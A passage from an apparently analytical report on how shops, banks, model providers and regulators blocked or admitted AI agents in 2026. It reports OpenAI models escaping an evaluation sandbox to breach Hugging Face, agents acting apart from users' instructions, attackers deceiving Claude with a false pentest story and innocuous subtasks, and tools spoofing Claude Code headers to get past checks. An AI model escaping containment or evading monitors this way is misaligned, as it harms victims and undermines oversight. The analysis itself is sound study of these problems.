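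Let q be the chance that a platform admits an agent that names itself, and h the chance that it catches one that doesn't. If access is all that matters to the operator, naming the agent pays only when

q > 1 − h

If a platform refuses every agent that names itself, an agent does better by hiding, even against a detector that catches 95% of hidden agents. If the platform admits 80% of named agents, it needs to catch only a little over 20% of hidden ones for naming to be the better choice. Better detection therefore does little to encourage agents to name themselves unless the platform also admits some of those that do. A platform that admits every named agent can use a poor detector, which could be set to produce very few false alarms.

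Platforms can also reward agents that identify themselves, for example with higher rate limits or fewer puzzles. Pattison and colleagues ask agents to identify themselves, and in return they want platforms to disclose how they treat agents and to restrict them only as far as a concrete harm requires. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) foresees a two-tier web, where identified and trusted agents get access and anonymous ones face restrictions. That would reward honesty but could shut out new developers whom no platform trusts yet.

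*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes a system in which a site could separate wanted bots from unwanted ones and limit how often they send requests, without linking any request to a particular sender. A shop could then no longer pick out and refuse a competitor's agent, which would remove one of the main reasons for agents to hide. The shop would also find it harder to trace a harmful order to the company whose agent placed it.

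## Reports of agents blocked by shops, banks and other platforms

A shop that blocks an agent may lose a sale, a risk that researchers testing detectors don't face. Many more platforms had to decide whether to block agents in autumn 2026, as consumers began using personal agents such as Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots and Instinct. The Verge and TechCrunch reported several refusals in October. Most of the evidence comes from press reports, company statements and users' complaints, which show what platforms decided better than what happened afterwards.

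### Amazon's block on Muse

Meta released Muse, an agent that people use through a phone app, in the United States in early September 2026. It passed 730,000 downloads within five days, according to Deutscher's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf* (2026). Bishop's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026) reported that Amazon first asked Meta to remove its store from Muse entirely. Meta refused, and on September 20 Amazon blocked the agent and notified its customers.

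Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use, which require agents to name themselves in every request. According to Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, robots.txt didn't help because Muse had no name that Amazon could list there. Manic also claims that Amazon could no longer use the CFAA, but that claim is probably too strong. The August ruling on Perplexity's Comet concerned a browser on the customer's computer, whereas Meta runs each copy of Muse in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on Meta's infrastructure. If Muse's requests to shops also come from there, Amazon would have a better argument under the CFAA against Meta than it had against Perplexity.

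Amazon complained mainly that Muse did not identify itself when buying things, and that it could open a customer's account pages and purchase history if the customer asked. According to Deutscher, Amazon saw this as "an undisclosed third party moving through customer accounts".

Meta had added a second agent, Sentinel, which reviews sensitive actions such as purchases and keeps card numbers and passwords away from Muse. This reduces the risk of theft or a mistaken order, but it doesn't notify Amazon that an agent is shopping. Meta could still, in theory, see the data in a customer's copy of Muse, although it was testing a version that would make this impossible.

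Meta partly addressed the complaint about identification in October, when it began signing some of Muse's requests. It is also developing Poppy, a standard for personal agents, with the customer service company Sierra. Under Poppy, an agent would identify itself to a business and obtain the customer's permission, according to *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026). Neither step obliges Amazon to admit Muse, because Amazon's terms let it turn away even agents that identify themselves.

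Meta also responded by making agreements with other shops, including Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy, that allow Muse to shop on their sites, according to The Verge's report as quoted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026). The block therefore did not stop Muse, a well-known agent, from shopping elsewhere.

It is much less clear what Muse's users did. Someone who had asked Muse to buy paper towels on Amazon might have let it buy them from Walmart, bought them on Amazon by hand, or tried another agent. Amazon would make the sale without an agent if the customer bought by hand, but lose it if Muse went to Walmart. If the customer switched to an agent that Amazon couldn't recognise, the block would have made Amazon's problem worse. Amazon can't distinguish these outcomes using its own records, because a lost customer and one who has stopped using Muse both disappear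 from its count of Muse visits. Meta could learn more by checking what users asked Muse to do next.

If an agent blocked by Amazon goes to a shop with weaker checks instead, the block may protect Amazon without making a harmful purchase less likely.

Meta's shares rose by more than 11% on the day after the block, which Deutscher reads as a sign that investors expected Muse to stay popular. One day's share price is weak evidence, however, because investors were also reacting to Muse's early success.

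Users of Grok, Instinct and Dots reported that their agents could not use Amazon either. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, replied that maybe he "should start a competitor to Amazon".

### Bans written into terms of service

Williams-Sonoma, which also owns Pottery Barn, emailed customers about new terms in October 2026. The terms forbid customers to let an agent, assistant or other AI software use their accounts or buy things for them without the company's written permission, according to KQED's *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen?* (2026). Any automated tool that uses the sites must identify itself. The company can also block a third party, even when the customer has "purported to authorize such access".

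Under this wording, a customer's consent is not enough. The wording also relies on the power to set rules for customers, which the Ninth Circuit left to shops in August. KQED reports that customers are responsible for anything done through their accounts, even without their approval. A customer whose agent orders the wrong sofa might therefore have to pay for it and also be penalized for using the agent.

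Williams-Sonoma did not give KQED a reason for its new terms in time for publication. It has its own AI assistant, Olive, so it may have had a commercial reason to keep other assistants out. The terms do not help the company recognise an agent, so they mainly restrain customers who read them and agent makers who care about them.

eBay banned unauthorised buying agents in February 2026. It added them to a general clause against robots and scrapers, so even an agent that only fills a basket would need permission. InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Parvez's article, presents eBay's rule as an example of a company controlling automated access for commercial reasons. An auction site also has a fairness reason for such a rule, since software can react to a new listing much faster than a person can.

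United Airlines followed in November. It said agents might expose sensitive personal information or make unintended purchases, according to Delaware Public Media's *United Airlines bans AI bots from booking flights* (2026). Both concerns are reasonable for an airline, which handles passport details and sells tickets that can be expensive to change.

United still wants people to find its flights, so its terms let search engines index public pages, but they require written permission for agents (Southern, 2026, *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open*). The terms also forbid grounding, which means supplying an AI model with outside information to base its answers on. This ban may be hard to enforce because chatbots can get United's information through the search indexes it permits. The rule on booking is easier to enforce because a passenger has to give a name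 and pay, which gives United more chances to check.

### Yelp's price and X's threat

Yelp told TechCrunch that it admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme. In a consultant's commentary, *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, Neely (2026) calls this "a price list, not a principle" and suggests that some of the other refusals may also be negotiating positions. Meta also gave a commercial reply to the blocks on Muse, saying, according to Neely, that a business that turns away a personal agent turns away the customer behind it.

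A licence gives Yelp money and some control, because it identifies the agent's maker and creates a contract that Yelp can cancel if the agent misbehaves. But a maker's ability to pay doesn't show that its agent is safe, and a fee favours large companies, as Reddit's API prices did in 2023.

X's head of product instead threatened to ban anyone who experimented with OpenClaw-style automation. Pattison and colleagues treat this as an example of platforms turning to deterrence as their technical barriers weaken. A threat can also reach people who run their own agents. WhatsApp could ban chatbots by changing the terms for the companies that offered them, but OpenClaw's users each run a separate copy, so X has no single operator to refuse or charge. The threat alone doesn't show how many accounts X banned, or how many people stopped using agents there.

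### Unexplained and accidental blocks

Some reports don't show whether the agent was blocked deliberately. The Verge wrote that Delta Air Lines was preventing agents from booking tickets. According to InternetUA, Delta told TechCrunch only that it had no integration for bookings by outside agents, and did not confirm that it was deliberately blocking any particular one. Users also said their agents had stopped working on Cars.com and Amtrak. The Verge wrote that this might mean other companies were quietly blocking agents, and Pattison and colleagues argue that platforms often secretly block agents or degrade their access.

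Muse ran into checks on Walmart's site even though Walmart was one of Meta's partners and had invited the agent. The checks ask visitors to confirm that they are human, and Walmart said it had not created them to stop Muse, which was apparently caught by defences meant for other software. A user would see much the same failed order on Amazon, which had banned Muse, so a failed order alone does not show that a platform has banned an agent.

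An outsider could try to distinguish a deliberate block from an accidental one by attempting the same purchase by hand, with Muse, and with an automated browser that doesn't belong to any known product. If the shop blocks both Muse and the other browser, its ordinary anti-bot system is probably responsible, but if it blocks only Muse, a rule against Muse is more likely. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* made a similar comparison for crawlers, but the news reports about shopping agents rely mostly on single failed attempts.

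| Platform | Main means of enforcement | Evidence that the block was deliberate | Known response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Technical block | Amazon announced it | Meta partnered with other shops |
| Williams-Sonoma | Terms, with a right to block | New terms | Unknown |
| eBay | Terms | Explicit ban | Unknown |
| United | Terms | New terms and public reasons | Unknown |
| Yelp | Paid licence | Yelp stated the policy | Unknown |
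| X | Threat of account bans | Public statement | Unknown |
| Delta | Unclear | Users' reports, which Delta hasn't confirmed | Users complained |
| Cars.com and Amtrak | Unclear | Users' reports only | Users complained |
| Walmart | Human-verification checks | The company said it was accidental | Walmart remained a Meta partner |

### Banks allow reading but not payments

On October 13, 2026, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank would not let "just any outside agent" in because the risk to clients and the bank was too great. A spokesperson told Hong that JPMorgan stops agents it detects using customers' login details. The bank still supports data sharing through open banking providers, which collect account information with the customer's permission.

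JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said that some agents move money by using shared login details and reading information from the screen, which he called insecure. The executives also warned that customers could be liable if an agent using their details did something they didn't want, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). JPMorgan said it was working on a safer way to support agents.

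According to *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026), Charles Schwab, a large brokerage, also blocks agents that try to log in to clients' accounts. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, argued that neither Schwab nor the client can fully control an outside system that has the client's password. Schwab plans to let outside AI models see balances and help with research through Schwab's software interfaces, but not transfer money, according to *Необхідні обмеження* (InternetUA, 2026), a summary of a Gizmodo report. Schwab has also announced its own assistant, Charley, which will not trade at first.

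Several large banks adopted the same distinction within a week. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that outside agents could see customers' accounts but could not move money on their own. An agent with read-only access can't make a payment even if it has misunderstood its instructions or an attacker has hijacked it. But an agent with the customer's password can do almost anything the customer can, so the read-only limit works only if the banks keep agents from using passwords.

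Muse could already read accounts another way. Its users can connect them through Plaid, a company that links apps to banks, to share their balances, transactions and investments. Meta declined to tell Hong whether Muse could still offer financial help if more banks restricted agents.

Banks differ in what they let agents do. In August 2026, the German bank Scalable Capital opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. They could place trades if the customer approved each one, but they couldn't make payments or withdraw money. Requiring approval keeps a person involved in the risky step, but it would give little protection to a customer who approves every trade without reading it.

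A bank's refusal probably limits an agent more than a shop's does. Muse can buy paper towels from another retailer, but it can't use another bank to pay a bill with money in a customer's JPMorgan account unless the customer moves the money first.

### Counting the attempts that get through

Wurster said that Schwab was blocking dozens of attempts by agents each week, not yet hundreds. He took the low number as a sign that people were not ready to trust AI with their finances. That conclusion depends on Schwab catching most attempts, because the count excludes any it missed.

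| Share caught (d) | Attempts per week | Blocked | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 53 | 50 | 3 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |

Wurster would receive the same weekly report in all three cases. A fall in blocked attempts would be just as hard to interpret, because customers might have given up on agents or the agents might have become harder to recognise.

A bank could estimate d, the share of agents it catches, by sending its own test agents into dummy accounts. If it caught 120 out of 200, d would be about 60%, and for every 50 attempts it blocked, it could estimate that it had missed about 33 more. The bank would still learn little about agents unlike the ones it tested.

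Some agents do seem to get through. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on unnamed sources, says major US banks had found outside agents working inside customers' accounts. In most cases the customer had given the agent permission and login details, although most banks require people to log in themselves. Some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. One bank executive said it was hard to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent or the agent had gone rogue.

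Reuters could not immediately verify the Axios report, and the report did not say that each bank it named had confirmed an incident. Mills's sources said Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents. The bank said it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", which doesn't rule out agents that customers had invited, since it may not count those as rogue.

News reports about shops and airlines also miss successful evasion. People complain online when a site blocks their agent, but someone whose agent gets past a ban undetected has nothing to complain about and may lose an account by mentioning it. A long list of reported blocks could therefore mean either that enforcement is very effective or that many agents go unnoticed.

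### How banks dealt with password sharing before

Banks had a similar dispute with budgeting services long before AI agents. From around 2000, these services asked customers for their online banking passwords. Their software regularly logged in as the customer and copied balances and transactions from the bank's pages, a practice known as screen scraping. The password gave the software more access than it needed, as with today's browser agents.

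Banks sometimes blocked data aggregators, the companies that collect account information for apps. In late 2015, several large US banks interrupted the aggregators' access, and some customers' budgeting apps stopped updating. Customers found the apps useful, and the aggregators had no equally good source for the data, so both the banks and the aggregators had a reason to agree on a different method of access.

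JPMorgan agreed to supply data through an API to Intuit, which then owned the budgeting app Mint, in 2017, and to Plaid in 2018. In a typical connection of this kind:

1. The app sends the customer to the bank's own login page.
2. The customer signs in there and chooses which accounts to share, so the app never sees the password.
3. The bank gives the aggregator a token that opens only the agreed information.
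4. The customer or the bank can later cancel the token without changing the password.

In early 2020, JPMorgan announced plans to stop apps from using customers' passwords. By then, honest companies had another way to access accounts, which probably made the ban easier to enforce. An agent whose maker can get a read-only token today has a similar reason to stop asking for passwords. An agent that needs to pay bills has no such reason as long as banks refuse to allow payments through an API.

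The API also gave JPMorgan a way to charge. In July 2025, the bank told aggregators that they would have to pay for customers' data. It argued that it had spent heavily on a secure system and that aggregators were overusing the system. By the bank's own count, aggregators had made 1.89 billion requests in June, and customers had started only 13% of them. The aggregators and the apps that relied on them replied that the data belonged to customers and that the fees could put small companies out of business. A federal rule issued in 2024 would have prohibited such fees, but banks had challenged it in court and the regulator was reconsidering it.

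Plaid agreed to pay in September 2025, and other large aggregators reached agreements by November. This improved security because fewer companies held passwords, but it also gave the bank more bargaining power over companies that sometimes competed with it. Agent makers could face the same trade-off if they accept official access.

The history is less informative about unidentified agents. Plaid and Intuit were established companies that could sign contracts, and they had a lasting interest in staying connected to banks. A person running an agent at home may prefer to keep using a password if the bank can't tell the agent from a human customer.

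### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Dimon's phrase "rogue agents" can describe two very different problems. One is Muse entering an account at a customer's request. The other is agents breaking into systems without anyone's permission, which a ban on sharing passwords does little to stop.

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They accessed some internal datasets and several credentials used by its services, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16. The company found no evidence that they had tampered with public models or datasets. When it reported the intrusion to law enforcement, it did not know whose agents they were or which model they used.

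These agents got in by exploiting a weakness rather than under any access terms for customers or developers, so Hugging Face couldn't stop them by changing a price or closing their account. It had to fix the weakness and rebuild the affected machines, and it also cancelled and replaced the affected credentials.

Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the models had escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation, and one of them lacked the standard safety filters. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

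The intrusion complicates the distinction between known products and unidentified agents. OpenAI is easy to find and has a great deal to lose, but Hugging Face couldn't use that as leverage until it knew the agents belonged to OpenAI. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have decided to break in, so the threat of a penalty could only have given the company a stronger reason to contain its tests in advance. OpenAI said it added new controls afterwards.

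Criminals are less likely to come forward. Hong cites a research note by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, about a campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly breached at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 credit card records from two of them. A shop's ban on Muse would not have affected that campaign.

During its own investigation, Hugging Face's staff also tried to use leading commercial AI models to analyse the more than 17,000 events in the attack logs. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers, and finished the analysis in hours rather than the days they said it would usually take.

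## What happens when a model provider cuts an agent off

A model provider's refusal stops an agent everywhere, but only until its operator switches to another model, as Hugging Face's investigators did.

### What the provider sees

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out an inbox. Software on the user's computer, often called a harness, sends the provider the instruction, a list of available tools and the emails it has read so far. The model replies with a tool call, such as a command to delete email 14. The harness deletes the email and reports the result in its next request. The provider can refuse any of these requests, and it usually knows what the user asked for.

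Repeated checks make a weak monitor more useful. If the monitor catches each harmful request with probability d, and its chances are independent, it catches a job of n requests at least once with probability

1 − (1 − d)^n

If a monitor has a 10% chance of catching each request in a harmful job, it would catch 88% of harmful jobs that take 20 requests. False alarms add up in the same way, so a monitor that wrongly flags one innocent request in a thousand would interrupt about 2% of innocent jobs of that length. These figures assume that the chances are independent, which is rarely true in practice, because an operator who makes one step look harmless can usually do the same for the others.

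The provider also has limited knowledge and control of what an agent does. It learns only what the harness reports, so a user can describe a real company's network as a practice target. It doesn't control whether a tool call goes ahead. OpenClaw's *Anthropic*, its documentation for using Claude, explains that OpenClaw keeps control of tool approvals. If a developer serves thousands of customers with one API key, the provider may not know which customer gave an instruction. An operator can send different parts of a job to different providers. Once a model has written a program, the program can run repeatedly without contacting the model again.

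### An old rule and a cheap subscription

In 2026, OpenClaw's users discovered how much they depended on a model provider's access terms. Many ran their agents on Claude subscriptions, which cost between $20 and $200 a month. Anthropic's API instead charges by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. A user quoted by VentureBeat estimated that a month's work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, could easily cost more than $1,000 at API prices.

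The European version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) already prohibited automated access unless the customer used an API key or had explicit permission. But for months people could break this rule without much trouble. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, logged in with a subscriber's account and sent headers that made its requests look as if they came from Claude Code.

In January 2026, Anthropic began blocking software that imitated Claude Code. Thariq Shihipar, who works on the program, said that outside harnesses caused bugs and usage patterns that Anthropic couldn't diagnose. The new safeguards also banned some accounts by mistake, which Anthropic began to restore. Like a shop, Anthropic had difficulty recognising what software was making a request, even though it knew which account the request came from.

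OpenCode's developers immediately launched a $200 monthly plan that reportedly used a business API connection. They also announced that they would work with OpenAI to let OpenAI's subscribers use their plans in OpenCode. The block ended one way of paying for the agent, but OpenCode's users had two others.

The rule was still hard to follow. In February, Anthropic changed its documentation to forbid using a subscription login in any other product or tool. After an outcry, it said nothing was changing, according to Engineer's Codex's *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained*.

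### Google bans users and lets them back

The same month, Google went further than X, which had only threatened to ban people who ran such agents. Without warning, Google cut off subscribers who had connected OpenClaw to Antigravity, its coding platform. Some of them were on a plan that cost $250 a month. VentureBeat reported that Varun Mohan, who ran Antigravity, blamed a surge of "malicious usage" that had made the service worse for everyone else. He was referring to heavy use through outside tools and did not accuse the agents of harming anyone.

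Google said the bans blocked access only to Antigravity, but some users said they had lost their whole Google accounts or access to another coding tool, Gemini CLI. For someone who keeps email and photos in the same account, even a small risk of losing the whole account is serious.

Some of those users hadn't meant to break a rule. One wrote in *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a thread on Google's developer forum, that OpenClaw had silently switched its default login to Antigravity. The user noticed only after the agent had held several conversations.

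On February 27, Google announced that it was restoring access for everyone it had restricted for using outside tools. But it kept its rule against them and named OpenClaw, OpenCode and Claude Code as prohibited, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). It told people who wanted to use such tools with its Gemini models to get an API key. Google's *License, Terms of Service, and Privacy Notices* for Gemini CLI warns that users who connect OpenClaw through their login may lose their accounts. Google seems to have kept enforcing the rule. In *Request for Account Review* (2026), a user describes losing access in mid-April after trying OpenCode.

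### The end of subscription cover

Anthropic's larger change came on April 4. In an email reproduced in the forum post *Tell HN*, Anthropic told subscribers that their plans would no longer cover outside harnesses, starting with OpenClaw. People could still use OpenClaw with a Claude login by turning on "extra usage", which Anthropic billed separately, or they could use an API key.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, gave capacity as the reason. He said Anthropic had not designed its subscriptions for the way these tools used them, Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reported. An estimated 135,000 copies of OpenClaw were running at the time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026), and some could work all day. Anthropic offered a credit worth one month's subscription, discounts on extra usage and refunds.

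Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and joined OpenAI in February, suspected another motive. He accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's popular features before shutting out open-source tools. But The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) also reports that Cherny contributed improvements to OpenClaw that would lower its users' API bills. His contributions fit the capacity explanation somewhat better than a plan to destroy a competitor, though Anthropic could have had both reasons.

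Romain Huet of OpenAI said on March 30 that people should be able to use their ChatGPT subscriptions wherever they liked, according to Willison. On May 2, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that subscribers could sign in to OpenClaw with their ChatGPT accounts. The Next Web's *OpenAI just turned ChatGPT into the backend for the most popular open-source* project put the cost at $23 a month, including $3 for a service that manages the agent. OpenClaw had become expensive to run on Claude, but it could now run on GPT-5.4 for about the price of the cheapest Claude plan.

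Anthropic then loosened its position in stages. KOCPC reported that by April 21, OpenClaw's documentation said Anthropic staff had allowed OpenClaw to work through Claude Code's command-line program again. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced a separate monthly credit for outside tools in May, and that subscribers replied angrily. Anthropic paused that plan on June 15. Its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) explains that use through outside apps would still count towards a subscriber's ordinary limits for the time being.

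Junaid (2026) found the policy less generous, describing in *Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* how signing in to another tool, Pi, in July still meant paying by the token. This may be because the tools connect differently. Anthropic's legal page for Claude Code lets people sign in to the unmodified program with their own subscriptions, but forbids other developers from routing requests through those subscriptions. OpenClaw's main way of using a subscription is to start the official program and let it handle the login.

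OpenClaw can also send requests directly with a subscriber's token, and these requests include a Claude Code version number. Anthropic's check on this number restricts newer models to up-to-date software and isn't a ban on OpenClaw. If Anthropic rejects the number as too old, OpenClaw takes the required version from the error message and tries again with that number.

### A price is not a rule of conduct

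Anthropic changed what OpenClaw users had to pay, but on April 5 a user who paid for extra usage could still have the agent do everything it had done on April 3. A ban on conduct would have stopped even paying customers' agents from taking specific actions, such as sending unsolicited messages.

The new price could still make people run their agents less. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* found that using the agent now cost $25 to $50 a day, and called this unacceptable. Over 30 days that is $750 to $1,500, or about four to seven times the price of Claude's $200 plan. A price like this discourages people who let an agent run all day for small conveniences more than it discourages a criminal who expects to make thousands of dollars from one job.

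Anthropic and Google attributed their restrictions on OpenClaw to demand on their systems, although safety would also have been a plausible reason. According to The Next Web, 824 of the 10,700 add-ons in OpenClaw's marketplace (nearly 8%) were confirmed malicious, and more than 30,000 copies of the software were open to the internet without a password. OpenAI opened its subscriptions to OpenClaw despite these problems.

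Earlier cut-offs were more openly commercial. In June 2025, the coding tool Windsurf announced that Anthropic was withdrawing nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for Claude 3 models with less than a week's notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, though he also mentioned a shortage of computing power. Windsurf removed direct access for free users, let customers supply their own API keys and promoted Google's Gemini. It restored direct access for paying users some weeks later.

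| Date | Who lost access | Main reason given or reported | What they could still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Windsurf, to most of its Claude capacity | OpenAI's expected purchase and limited capacity | Customers' own keys, Gemini |
| August 2025 | OpenAI, to Claude's API | Breach of rules for competitors | Its own models |
| January 2026 | xAI staff, to Claude through the coding tool Cursor | A policy on competitors | Other models |
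| January 2026 | Tools that imitated Claude Code | Bugs and unusual usage | The paid API |
| February 2026 | Google subscribers using outside tools | Worse service for others | A Gemini API key |
| April 2026 | Claude subscribers using OpenClaw | Capacity | Extra usage or an API key |

These cases show that a provider can quickly change which software uses its models and who pays. They are poor evidence that a provider will use this power to prevent harm, because none of the six cut-offs was a response to something an agent had done to an outsider.

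### Bans for misuse

Providers also ban customers for misuse, and they describe some cases in their own reports. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it, with some ransom demands exceeding $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts involved, but only after the thefts.

Anthropic discovered a larger operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had told Claude that they worked for a security company testing its clients' defences, and they divided the attacks into small tasks that looked innocent. The false story worked for a time, even though Anthropic could see the instructions and tool calls. According to Anthropic, Claude did 80% to 90% of the work in a campaign against about 30 targets, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic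 took ten days to trace the full operation, banning accounts as it found them.

A ban doesn't necessarily end an operation. OpenAI's October 2024 report on misuse included a Russian influence campaign it called Stop News, which appeared again in its report a year later. In February 2026, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it for help with a report suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. OpenAI learned of this only because the user returned to ChatGPT.

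Like Schwab's count of blocked agents, such reports include only detected cases, so they cannot show how much misuse providers miss. They do show that a ban can interrupt a serious operation, though usually after it has begun.

### Thousands of accounts for copying a model

Providers find it harder to enforce a ban when the banned customer has other accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, in which a company asks a strong model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers.

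Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges from the accounts and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average is only about 670 exchanges per account. According to Axios, a single coding agent can generate thousands of requests, so many of these accounts may have looked no busier than an ordinary developer's. Anthropic had to discover that the accounts belonged together, which is the difficulty Douceur identified in his work on multiple identities.

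Some of the accounts came from resellers that give customers access to Claude where Anthropic doesn't offer it. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. Anthropic reported that when it banned one account, another took its place.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

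Anthropic produced these figures and used them to argue for stricter export controls on AI chips, which would also hold back its competitors. The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much each company's model improved, and DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges may have made little difference. But a provider can't recover answers the customer has already saved by closing the account, just as Facebook could not recall the profiles that Cambridge Analytica had bought.

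### Models that anyone can run

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without an account, so its developer can't see the instructions, refuse a request or withdraw the copy. The user can also retrain the model to refuse fewer requests. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have all released model weights. If these companies did improve their models by copying Claude, some of the abilities that Anthropic controls through accounts are now also available in models that it can't withdraw.

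After Anthropic's April change, some OpenClaw users looked into running models locally to escape usage limits, Axios reported. A local model may not be able to do the job.

In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. A provider that refuses a task only its newest model can do would therefore delay the operator by about that long, which could be enough time to fix a software flaw the model had found. There would be no delay for jobs that older models already do well, such as writing spam or filling in forms.

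Averages can also hide differences that matter for agents. If one model completes each step correctly 99% of the time and another 97%, their chances of completing 50 steps without an error are 61% and 22%. An operator with time to retry may accept the weaker model, but someone breaking into a closely watched network may get only one attempt. This may be why the Chinese state group used Claude in 2025, although it could have used open-weight models without a provider reporting it. Attackers who chose open-weight models would not appear in Anthropic's records.

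Computing needs are the other obstacle. Storing a model's weights takes roughly

memory in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Parameters are the individual numbers in the weights. A model with 20 billion of them, stored at four bits each, needs about 10 gigabytes, which fits on a good home computer. A model with a trillion parameters stored the same way needs 500 gigabytes, which takes at least seven 80-gigabyte chips, not counting the memory for the agent's work.

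Renting eight such chips at $2 an hour each would cost an operator $384 a day, far more than the $25 to $50 that the Forrester analyst paid for one busy agent. Renting them would save money once they replaced 8 to 16 such agents, if they could run them all at an acceptable speed. A hobbyist with one agent therefore has a good reason to stay with a hosted model, but a criminal group or a company with dozens of agents does not.

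The hobbyist can also buy access to an open-weight model from a company that hosts it. OpenClaw's documentation lists subscription-style plans from the Chinese providers Qwen, MiniMax and Z.AI alongside OpenAI's. A host can refuse a customer, just as Anthropic can, but several hosts may offer the same model. In that case, a banned customer needs to do little more than open an account with another host, and the agent will work as it did before.

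An operator who rents chips still depends on the cloud company that owns them. That company can shut down the machines, but it normally can't see what the agent is doing on them, so it would need a complaint or other outside evidence before it had a reason to act.

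## Regulators, lawmakers and the dispute over who should decide

Amazon, Google and Anthropic each decided which outside software to refuse without needing anyone's approval. In 2026, regulators and lawmakers began to challenge that freedom. The European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition rules, ordered Meta to readmit AI companies it had shut out of WhatsApp. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner proposed a law that would require the largest platforms to admit registered agents.

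### Meta's ban on rival assistants in WhatsApp

Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through the WhatsApp for Business API. A travel agency can use it to answer customers, and until January 2026 an AI company could use it to offer an assistant that people messaged like any other contact. Ribera (2026), the EU commissioner in charge of competition, named ChatGPT, Perplexity, Luzia and Poke among these assistants in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*.

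On October 15, 2025, Meta changed the WhatsApp API's terms to ban general-purpose AI assistants from January 15, 2026. The company's own assistant, Meta AI, remained on WhatsApp. A French start-up called Agentik, a Spanish rival and Poke's developer complained to the European Commission, according to The News International's *EU orders Meta to allow free WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026). On December 4, the Commission opened an investigation into whether Meta had abused a dominant position. Italy's competition authority moved faster and imposed temporary measures that same month. WhatsApp has 37 million users in Italy, according to PPC Land.

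EU competition investigations have no deadline and can take years. In the meantime, the Commission can impose interim measures if a company appears at first sight to have broken the rules and waiting would risk serious and irreparable harm to competition. It had last used this power in 2019. The European Commission's *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures* (2026) gives most of the dates that followed:

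- On February 9, 2026, the Commission told Meta that it intended to impose interim measures.
- On March 4, Meta lifted the ban but introduced a fee for AI assistants.
- In April, the Commission replied that the fee had the same effect as the ban. It also extended its case to Italy.
- In May, Meta offered a month of free access, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.
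- On June 9, the Commission ordered Meta to restore the terms that applied before October 15, 2025, under which AI assistants had free access.

The European Commission ordered Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp and gave it five working days to comply (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). If it doesn't, Meta could face fines of up to 10% of its annual turnover, plus daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first.

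### Why a fee can amount to a ban

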